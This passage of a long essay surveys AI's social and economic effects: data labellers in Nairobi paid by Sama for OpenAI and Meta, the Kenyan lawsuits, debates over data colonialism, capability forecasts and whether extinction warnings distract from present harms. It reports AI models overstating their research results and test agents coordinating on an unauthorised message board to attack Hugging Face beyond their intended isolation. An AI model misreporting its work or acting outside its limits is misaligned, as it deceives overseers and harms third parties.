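- **Algorithmic oppression** occurs when automated systems reinforce an existing hierarchy, for instance through predictive policing based on records of discriminatory arrests.
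- **Algorithmic exploitation** occurs when companies take unfair advantage of people, through badly paid labelling or by testing products where legal protection is weak.
- **Algorithmic dispossession** occurs when rules concentrate power or assets in a few hands. Richer countries, for example, have had far more influence than African or South American ones over ethical guidelines for AI.

Mohamed and colleagues cite Cambridge Analytica as an example of unfair testing. They write that it developed its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. This account fits Nigeria better, since Kenya's election came after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election, both in 2016.

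Mohamed and colleagues want AI researchers to question the assumptions in their own technical work, learn from the communities their systems affect, and develop the systems with those communities. Couldry and Mejias seek economic and social change that goes well beyond research practice.

### Who directs the work of labelling

Readers can accept the evidence about data workers without accepting the colonial comparison. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both at Microsoft Research, report on a five-year study of people in India and the United States who did online piecework, such as labelling images and checking text. They argue that each advance in automation creates new jobs for people, doing work that machines can't yet do. These jobs are the kind of new human tasks included in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but many are temporary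 and badly paid, and the customer may never know that a person did the work.

Gray and Suri also found that workers were less isolated than one would expect from the platforms' design. They warned each other about bad clients, shared well-paid tasks and sometimes helped each other complete them. Many valued being able to choose their hours, though they spent unpaid time searching for work and could lose their accounts without explanation.

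Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, studied how much judgment labellers can exercise. In 2020, she, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang published fieldwork from companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, where clients chose the categories and managers checked that workers applied them. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Julian Posada examined 210 sets of instructions and interviewed workers in Latin America. Workers who thought a category was wrong risked losing pay or future tasks if they said so.

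Miceli's research suggests that AI developers, who often blame labeling errors on careless or prejudiced workers, should also examine the instructions those workers receive. A client in California can decide how a worker in Buenos Aires must classify a face, and a model may then apply that classification to people in many other countries.

### The price of a filter for ChatGPT

OpenAI needed labelled examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse to train a filter to detect such material. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported in January 2023 that, from November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Nairobi. The labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

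OpenAI's contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, according to the investigation as quoted in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. About 36 people did the work, and each had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, according to the summary in PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*.

| | Per hour | Per nine-hour shift | Per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
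| Contract price | $12.50 | $112.50 | 45 to 75 cents |
| Take-home pay | $1.32 to $2 | $11.88 to $18 | about 5 to 12 cents |

Workers therefore took home about 11% to 16% of the contract price. The rest had to cover taxes on their pay and Sama's expenses before the company made any profit. Sama told TIME that these expenses included buildings, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. It also disputed the figures for workload and pay, saying that workers handled 70 passages a shift and could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, which would still be only 30% of the contract price.

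Responsibility, like the money, was divided. According to Business Today, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Sama managed pay and mental health support, and that workers could decline assignments without penalty. All four workers who spoke to TIME said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse.

The three contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours of labelling. At the reported rates, workers would have taken home between $21,000 and $32,000, so doubling their wages would have cost OpenAI a trivial amount. Labelling, like gallium, was a cheap input that the finished product needed, but the few dozen labellers in Nairobi had no control over the supply comparable to China's control of nearly all the gallium. They controlled only their own work. Sama ended the project eight months early, in February 2022, because of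 its effect on workers, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

Sama also moderated posts for Facebook, which Meta owns. Some moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour to watch videos of rapes and murders, according to *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2024). Several had travelled from other African countries for what they believed were call centre jobs, and some lost their moderating jobs after planning a strike.

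One of them, a South African named Daniel Motaung, sued both companies in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health care, which Meta and Sama deny. According to Toussaint Nothias, a researcher at New York University, Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the case because the company was not based in Kenya. In February 2023 a judge disagreed, partly because Meta earned advertising revenue there.

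Meta had meanwhile decided to end Sama's moderation work in Nairobi. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued, alleging that they had been unfairly dismissed and that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. A judge provisionally described Meta as their "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts using Meta's software, and ordered psychiatric care for them. Mediation failed later that year, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue. These rulings settled only whether Meta must answer the claims in Kenya, not whether it had harmed the workers. Both cases were still under way in March 2026.

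A third case concerns people affected by poor moderation. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. In 2021, Facebook users posted threats against one petitioner's father, the chemistry professor Meareg Amare, and a group of men shot him dead three weeks after the first post. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the court accepted the case because moderators in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook posts when the petitioners filed it in December 2022. Sama stopped that work three months later. Employing people in Kenya had exposed Meta to Kenyan law, so a company with no workers there might be harder to sue.

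Workers have also organised. More than 150 moderators began a union drive in 2023 (Hellerstein 2023, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). Members of the resulting African Content Moderators Union then worked with a Swiss non-profit to trace the hidden chains of subcontractors between workers and clients such as Meta and OpenAI, according to Rest of World. A Kenyan judgment lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

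Kenya's government has tended to side with the companies. In December 2024 President William Ruto announced a change in the law so that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter." But the bill would have protected outsourcing companies' clients, such as Meta, from lawsuits over their contractors' conduct. Its sponsor said it would attract jobs for unemployed young people. Mercy Mutemi, the workers' lawyer, told Perrigo that Kenya could have more jobs without accepting exploitation. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court, arguing that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally. In *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) found at least 12 publicly documented dealings between the state and large technology companies since 2023, many on terms the public cannot see.

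The fear of losing jobs was reasonable. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would dismiss 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended another contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Nzomo (2026) reports in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* that the work included data annotation as well as moderation. Neither account establishes whether Meta left because of the lawsuits, automation or something else.

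Muthoni describes a further suit against Meta and Sama in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November 2026, the rights group The Oversight Lab demanded compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

### Does the colonial comparison hold?

The communication scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord object that collecting data lacks the brutal physical violence of colonialism, and prefer the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers always used several methods, including law and supposedly scientific classification. That is true, but soldiers enforced the law in the colonies. Conquered populations had no choice comparable to refusing an app, even though refusing one makes people's social life or work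 somewhat harder.

Data also differs from land because a company can copy it without taking it away. A person whose photograph enters a training set still has the photograph but loses control over its use. That may matter a great deal, but it is a different kind of loss from losing a field. A review in Lawfare of Mejias and Couldry's later book *Data Grab* adds that talk of extraction can mislead, because data has no raw form. Somebody must first choose what to record and how to classify it. Couldry and Mejias largely agree, and already argue that comparing data to oil makes its collection seem natural.

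The comparison with land and labour fits the physical parts of the chain better. A mine uses up ore, a data centre competes with its neighbours for water, and a labeller cannot get back the hours spent reading descriptions of abuse. These burdens fall heavily on formerly colonised countries, but not only on them. The lithium mine Crawford describes is in Nevada, and Couldry and Mejias's *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025) applies their thesis to the American government. They hold that data colonialism can occur anywhere and does most damage where it overlaps with the legacy of older colonialism. This breadth lets the theory cover almost everyone with a phone, but makes it less useful than wages, labour law and the history behind them for explaining why the labellers were in Nairobi.

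Scholars also disagree about who has the power to act. The sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 that careless talk of colonialism presents people in formerly colonised countries as passive victims. Stefano Calzati, in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, thinks Couldry and Mejias assume colonialism has a fixed essence and so misunderstand China in particular. *Against decolonial reductionism* draws on Latin American thinkers to warn against invoking decolonial ideas too loosely. Mohamed and colleagues also caution against dividing the world into the powerful and the oppressed.

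Governments outside the rich world have used their power. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows at the 2019 G20 summit. In 2025 Congo suspended cobalt exports and later imposed quotas, which pushed up the price. Kenyan judges ruled against Meta while President William Ruto courted Meta's contractor. Couldry and Mejias answer that their theory of data colonialism leaves room for local resistance, and that a general pattern can work differently in each place. Empires also governed through local rulers, so support from a national government does not disprove the comparison with colonialism. But unlike a colonial governor, Ruto won an election and had voters who wanted jobs.

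A university in Nairobi can download a Chinese open-weight model, adapt it to Swahili and keep using it even if the developer later changes its terms. This weakens the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction, quoted by Mohamed and colleagues, that developing countries would become economically dependent on whichever power supplied their AI software. It also weakens Birhane's concern that imported systems leave no room for local products, since African developers can build on these models without paying for access.

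Defenders of the colonial analysis can reply that Couldry and Mejias had already named China as one of two centres of power. A free model still reflects its developer's choice of languages, data and forbidden subjects. Its users need imported chips or rented computing power, and they depend on a foreign developer for the next version. Free downloads therefore give countries more control over how they use a model but little over how companies produce it, and they don't help the miners and labellers who work at earlier stages.

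### Whether humanity was ever one party

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humanity could lose its influence over the systems that serve it. Their premise is that large systems broadly satisfy human preferences, but scholars of colonialism ask which people those systems served in the first place. The customer in the coffee example from *Gradual Disempowerment* lives in a rich country. Colonial governments and planters built much of the coffee trade, and many growers still earn little and have almost no say over the price. The premise is therefore more convincing from the customer's position than from the growers'.

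Treating humanity as one party also hides which countries might lose first. If AI replaced outsourced office work, the United States could tax its AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, but Kenya would have far less AI profit to tax. Some countries could then face absolute disempowerment while people in others were still getting richer.

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that colonial settlers who wanted land more than labour tended to remove or destroy the people living on it. That supports the fear that implicit alignment may not protect people whose work nobody needs. Slavery, however, is evidence that being needed is not enough to protect people either, as Acemoglu and Johnson's example of the cotton gin shows. Unlike enslaved people, Sama's labellers could legally leave, but refusing the work gave them little influence over OpenAI when other people needed the job.

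## How capable AI must be for each argument to hold

OpenAI had power over Sama's labellers without having AI that could replace them, and most of the other harms described so far required only simple software. Robodebt's error was to divide a year's wages by 26, which takes only basic arithmetic. Gradual disempowerment, however, requires AI that can do most of the work people now do for pay. Evidence that AI is weak would therefore seriously undermine Kulveit and colleagues' argument but barely affect the criticism of Robodebt.

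| Argument | What the technology must be able to do | What better AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies deny people a fair hearing | Match records and apply a formula | Fewer wrong decisions, but perhaps fewer officials who listen |
| Companies pay workers individually | Predict which offers each worker will accept | Closer predictions, so possibly lower pay |
| Companies take and control personal data | Record, copy and sort it | More uses for the same data |
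| A few firms control computing power | Enough to keep customers buying | More demand for chips and data centres |
| Automation lowers wages | Do some tasks slightly more cheaply than people | Could push wages either way |
| The labour share falls towards zero | Do nearly all paid work, including new tasks, more cheaply than people | The argument depends on it |
| States stop needing their citizens | Replace workers who pay taxes, and also officials, police and soldiers | The argument depends on it |

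Some harms require only that people trust the software or find it convenient to blame. Emily M. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Diella, a chatbot that Albania's prime minister declared a cabinet minister in September 2025. Diella was to decide who won public contracts, with the aim of preventing corruption. Bender reasons that if these decisions were purely mechanical, the government could automate them. If they require judgment, which Bender thinks far more likely, the politicians elected to exercise it are avoiding their duty. They could do this however well or badly the chatbot worked.

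People can also become attached to very simple programs. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, which used a short list of rules to turn a user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender thinks this happens because people make sense of language by imagining the mind behind it, even when a machine produced the words. AI may therefore influence what people feel and believe long before it can replace them at work, so the cultural part of the argument for gradual disempowerment needs less capable AI than the economic part.

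### *Stochastic Parrots* and *The AI Con*

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google, makes the best-known case for a limit on what language models can do. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and Bender, Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a system that strings words together according to probabilities learned from its training text, without reference to meaning.

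They supported this description with a theoretical argument and an experimental one. The theoretical argument is that languages pair forms, such as written words, with meanings, but training text contains only the forms, so a model has nothing to learn the meanings from. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people exchanging messages. It can keep up small talk, but it cannot help when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks.

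Some researchers argued from experiments that models passed tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which Google's model BERT had to pick the assumption that made an argument work. BERT chose correctly up to 77% of the time, three points below untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the right answers. When Niven and Kao rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

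Other objections in the paper do not depend on whether models understand anything. Even a model that understood its training text perfectly would still learn from an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI built the training data for its GPT-2 model from pages linked on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Developers of another dataset discarded every page containing a word from a list of about 400, which also removed writing by gay and transgender people who used some of those words about themselves.

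In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna extended the criticism to the whole industry. They call "AI" a marketing term for unrelated technologies, and they expect employers to use chatbots to justify making jobs worse rather than as real substitutes for workers. Techtonic (2025), a radio programme that interviewed them, recommended a report on a study of 25,000 workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. People who used AI saved 3% of their time on average, and only 3% to 7% of the resulting productivity gains reached their pay. The study covers Danish workplaces in 2023 and 2024, before agents could work on a task for hours.

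Bender's position has barely changed. In the encyclopedia article, completed in January 2026 and published in June, she maintains that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form" and that claims they can reason are unsupported guesses based on a limited set of tests. In November Gebru told the journalist Gil Duran, in *The real danger of AI* (2026), that the industry's data centres are not really necessary.

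Another critic, Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about AI, explains in *on flocks* that he stopped using the parrot description for agents and prefers "stochastic flocks" for systems in which several models work together. The Argument (2026) objects in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that the phrase described models trained only to predict text. Developers now train models further, for example by rewarding them when they solve a problem or write a program that works. A model trained this way still produces one piece of text after another, but the rewards have changed which piece it produces, so the parrot description gives little guidance about what the model will be able to do.

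### Invention, application and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument, which allows for very capable AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades and under human control. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species.

They divide technological change into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models. Innovation, or application, turns these into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Diffusion is the spread of those products as people and organisations take time to change how they work. Narayanan adds, in slides for a World Bank conference, that tests of a model cannot show whether a product based on it is useful.

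Factories are the standard historical example. Owners who replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building to suit the work. More recently, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but an outside study in 2021 found that it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use amounted to at most 3.5% of working hours.

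Speeding up some steps of a project helps less when other steps remain slow. Suppose a company needs 100 days to bring out a product: 40 for analysis and 60 for safety tests, permits and negotiations. If AI does the analysis instantly, the project still takes 60 days, so the company works about 1.7 times as fast. To work ten times as fast, it would have to eliminate 90 of the 100 days.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But their main argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers not to adopt their view merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them.

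In 2026, they gave capability more weight. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that builds better AI. He took that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and announced a research organisation to study what slows its effects. They still think the pace of these effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

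Some observers who accept this account of adoption still take AI seriously. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes a revolution that could take a century and calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". In remarks published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel told fellow historians in November that people are adopting generative AI in an entirely normal, even boring way.

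Critics on both sides reject calling AI a "normal" technology. Audrey Watters, a critic of technology in education, does so in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, rejects the label because AI, unlike electricity, might eventually do everything people can do. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing any task that AI still does badly, then train the next model on the recordings. On this view, the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will match the full range of human ability.

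That objection goes slightly too far, since AI could have an ability for years before hospitals or courts allowed anyone to use it. But it does expose a weakness in the comparison with electricity. Factory owners needed people to redesign their factories, whereas sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace the people who check it.

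### Acemoglu's 2024 forecast

Daron Acemoglu put numbers on the sceptical case in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu used the task model to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, over ten years:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect tasks worth about 19.9% of the economy. Another study suggested that automation would be worth the cost in only 23% of such cases within ten years, so the share of tasks was 19.9% × 23% ≈ 4.6%. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour made up 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost saving was 27% × 53.5% ≈ 14.4%.

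4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu then reduced the estimate to at most about 0.53%, because the experiments had tested tasks that are relatively easy for AI to learn. Doubling either input would double the unadjusted estimate.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
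| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula works best for small changes. The formula also leaves out new products and any speedup in scientific research.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own inputs in 2024, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Their middle estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about as much as Acemoglu expected in a decade.

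Acemoglu's inputs are based on older AI systems. The 23% figure came from research on computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a system built for one purpose. Companies can now rent a general model and use it for many tasks, at prices that have fallen quickly. The 27% figure came from experiments with the first generation of chatbots. Both inputs now look too low for what AI could profitably do, but the forecast is about what companies will actually do by about 2034, so nobody can yet say it was wrong.

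In a July 2026 essay, republished in translation by the Chinese website Huxiu (2026), Acemoglu still gives a similar figure, predicting that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely within ten years. He compares AI to speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers gained little from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems.

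Acemoglu now concedes more about AI's capabilities. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), a debate with the economist Joshua Gans, he wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities". He worries that the way laboratories pursue those capabilities produces a "distorted intelligence".

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest that 4% to 5% is more reasonable to expect, which is still far more than Acemoglu's formula implies.

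### The record to December 2026

AI has solved or helped solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation, open since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

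These proofs directly answer the experimental argument in *Stochastic Parrots*. BERT could pick the right answer because the test contained clues to it. An unsolved problem has no known answer, so it can't contain clues of that kind. The proofs of local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP also exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, so they could not have been accepted just because they sounded convincing.

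The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest model reached 41.3% in November 2026. The next-best models in Anthropic's comparison scored about 21%.

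At a score of 41.3%, AI still fails nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects also have a clear brief and a finished product, whereas many employees spend much of their time deciding what needs doing and dealing with colleagues. The index therefore shows that AI can do a large and growing share of remote project work, but not that it can fill the same share of jobs.

AI has done worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July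 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but those papers' authors rejected both results.

These results are compatible with the proofs. A mathematician knows when a proof is complete, and the proof checker Lean can verify it. Research on an open question also requires judging which experiments are worth running and whether the results mean anything, and no program can reliably check those judgments.

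### What the sceptics got wrong and right

The claim that language models succeed only by imitating the surface of text no longer fits what they have done. Philosophers can still debate whether a model that proves a famous conjecture understands it, but that question no longer helps predict which jobs AI can do. Bender and Hanna's expectation that chatbots would not really substitute for workers is also much less plausible than it was in 2025, at least for self-contained projects on a computer.

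Their warnings about unreliable products have held up better. Models that exaggerate their own research findings are a problem for any office that relies on their reports, and the exaggeration may get harder to notice as the writing improves. Bender's demand for severe testing before use applies to strong models as much as to weak ones, because a model's ability to prove theorems is no evidence that it can assess a claim for benefits. Companies can also oversell even a very good model.

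The argument for slow diffusion also still holds, although it has less evidence than its defenders sometimes suggest. Today's highest-scoring models are only weeks old, so productivity statistics and workplace surveys mostly reflect the use of weaker ones.

The timing of gradual disempowerment depends heavily on how quickly AI spreads through the economy. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths for the American economy up to 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even then, the labour share only falls from 60% to 45%, so employers would still depend on many people and governments could still tax their wages. In the mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage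 point to growth, and unemployment rises by only a tenth of a point.

Kulveit and colleagues set no date, however, so a delay does not refute their argument. To refute it, sceptics would need to show that AI will remain unable to do some large and valuable part of human work, or that people will keep that work for themselves even when AI could do it more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor make the second kind of claim when they expect people to go on supervising AI, and whether they are right depends on laws, customers and employers as well as on technology.

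## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, feared that people could lose control of their civilisation. They cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as evidence of the risks.

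Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell rejected the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognise them. But they thought that talk of imaginary "powerful digital minds" distracted from the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data, filling the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and take responsibility for the results.

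Critics have since made this reply into a broader argument, which combines four claims:

- Attention, money and legislators' time are limited, so extinction takes them from people whom AI is already harming.
- A product that could end humanity sounds extraordinarily powerful, so the warnings help to sell it.
- Alarm about the future lets companies propose rules that suit them and avoid liability under existing law.
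- The warnings come from an objectionable ideology, which puts hypothetical future people ahead of those alive today.

Any of these claims could be true while the others were false, and none would show that AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

### Competition for attention

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described immediate harms such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

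In experiments, headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract the public from immediate harms. But the experiments only measured answers given shortly after reading a few headlines. A person can also tick "very worried" for every risk in a questionnaire, while a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first.

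A dispute in New York comes closer to that kind of choice. In October 2026 the city council's speaker, Julie Menin, called a rare hearing of the whole council after an AI researcher and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of extinction. The local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America complained in *Rally* (New York City DSA, 2026) that the agenda contained vague new bills, although council members had already introduced others that would protect New Yorkers from present harms. That month, the technology journalist Paris Marx made a similar complaint about national politics in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, an interview with Goodman (2026).

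However, the hearing might not have happened without the warnings. The council summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and according to the branch only Meta agreed to send someone without the threat of a subpoena. Campaigners could then use the hearing to press for the older bills. Extinction warnings may therefore take up some of the time politicians spend on AI while also increasing the total.

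Government agencies with fixed budgets have less room for this. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That is a clearer case of one set of concerns displacing another, but the new priorities were mainly crime, cyberattacks and weapons, so national security was probably a bigger reason than fear of extinction for dropping bias.

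### Criti-hype

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." He was writing mostly about critics outside the companies, who took the industry's boasts at face value and recast them as dangers. One of his examples was Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, which relies on advertising companies' claims about their power over people's behaviour. The term can therefore apply to scholars of present harms as well as to people who fear extinction.

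In September 2026 the argument over criti-hype divided the American left. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, responded in Jacobin with *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that both men are probably sincere, but thinks their warnings still serve the industry. If AI is that dangerous, conscientious companies can claim that they must build it before less careful ones do, and that investors should give them enormous sums to do so.

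Branko Marcetic points to a more practical harm in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). He argues that exaggerating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and makes inexperienced users more likely to accept its mistakes. This objection applies equally to a cynical executive and a frightened researcher who overstate a product's abilities, because it does not depend on their motives.

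Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), also in Jacobin, replies to the sceptics from within the left. Phillips concedes that their suspicion is reasonable, because many of the people who now warn about AI come from the same circles that promoted cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, such as runaway nanotechnology or black holes from a particle accelerator, came to nothing. But Phillips argues that people who have heard many false alarms still need to look at the evidence for the next one, since the boy in the fable cried wolf in a place where there really were wolves.

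Phillips also points out that many people who call for precautions have no AI product to sell. They include independent academics, whistleblowers and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey's warning concerned banks' computer systems, so it supports Phillips's conclusion that AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics allow even if extinction is unlikely. It does not support Hubinger's estimate, which is a stronger claim. Phillips wants to confront those dangers with organised labour and government regulation together.

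Phillips finds the most troubling evidence in an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it believed it had isolated. According to METR, an independent evaluator, about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Seymour objects to talk of AI "goals" because he thinks a language model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, answers that the agents did not need to be conscious or plotting to pursue a task by methods that their makers had neither expected nor controlled.

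The AI Now Institute draws a different lesson from this kind of behaviour. According to its *Press* page, its research scientist Boyan Milanov holds the companies responsible because they failed to follow standard cybersecurity practice. That explanation is compatible with Phillips's, since a company can be negligent because it underestimates what its agents can do. Better security would reduce the danger under either explanation.

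It is therefore plausible that companies tolerate, and even repeat, warnings of extinction because the warnings make their products seem powerful. But a company can profit from a true statement, so this motive is little evidence of whether the warnings are true. The argument was also more persuasive when sceptics could add that the products barely worked.

### Rules that suit the companies

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of the main American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later Gebru discussed the agreement with Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She accused Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable products. In her view they are lobbying for self-regulation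 so that courts will not hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it.

Days earlier, the computer scientist Talia Ringer had made a related argument in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026). Ringer objects that companies use fear of their own tools to avoid responsibility for having made them. If people think of an AI agent as a creature that escaped, they may ask fewer questions about who failed to contain it.

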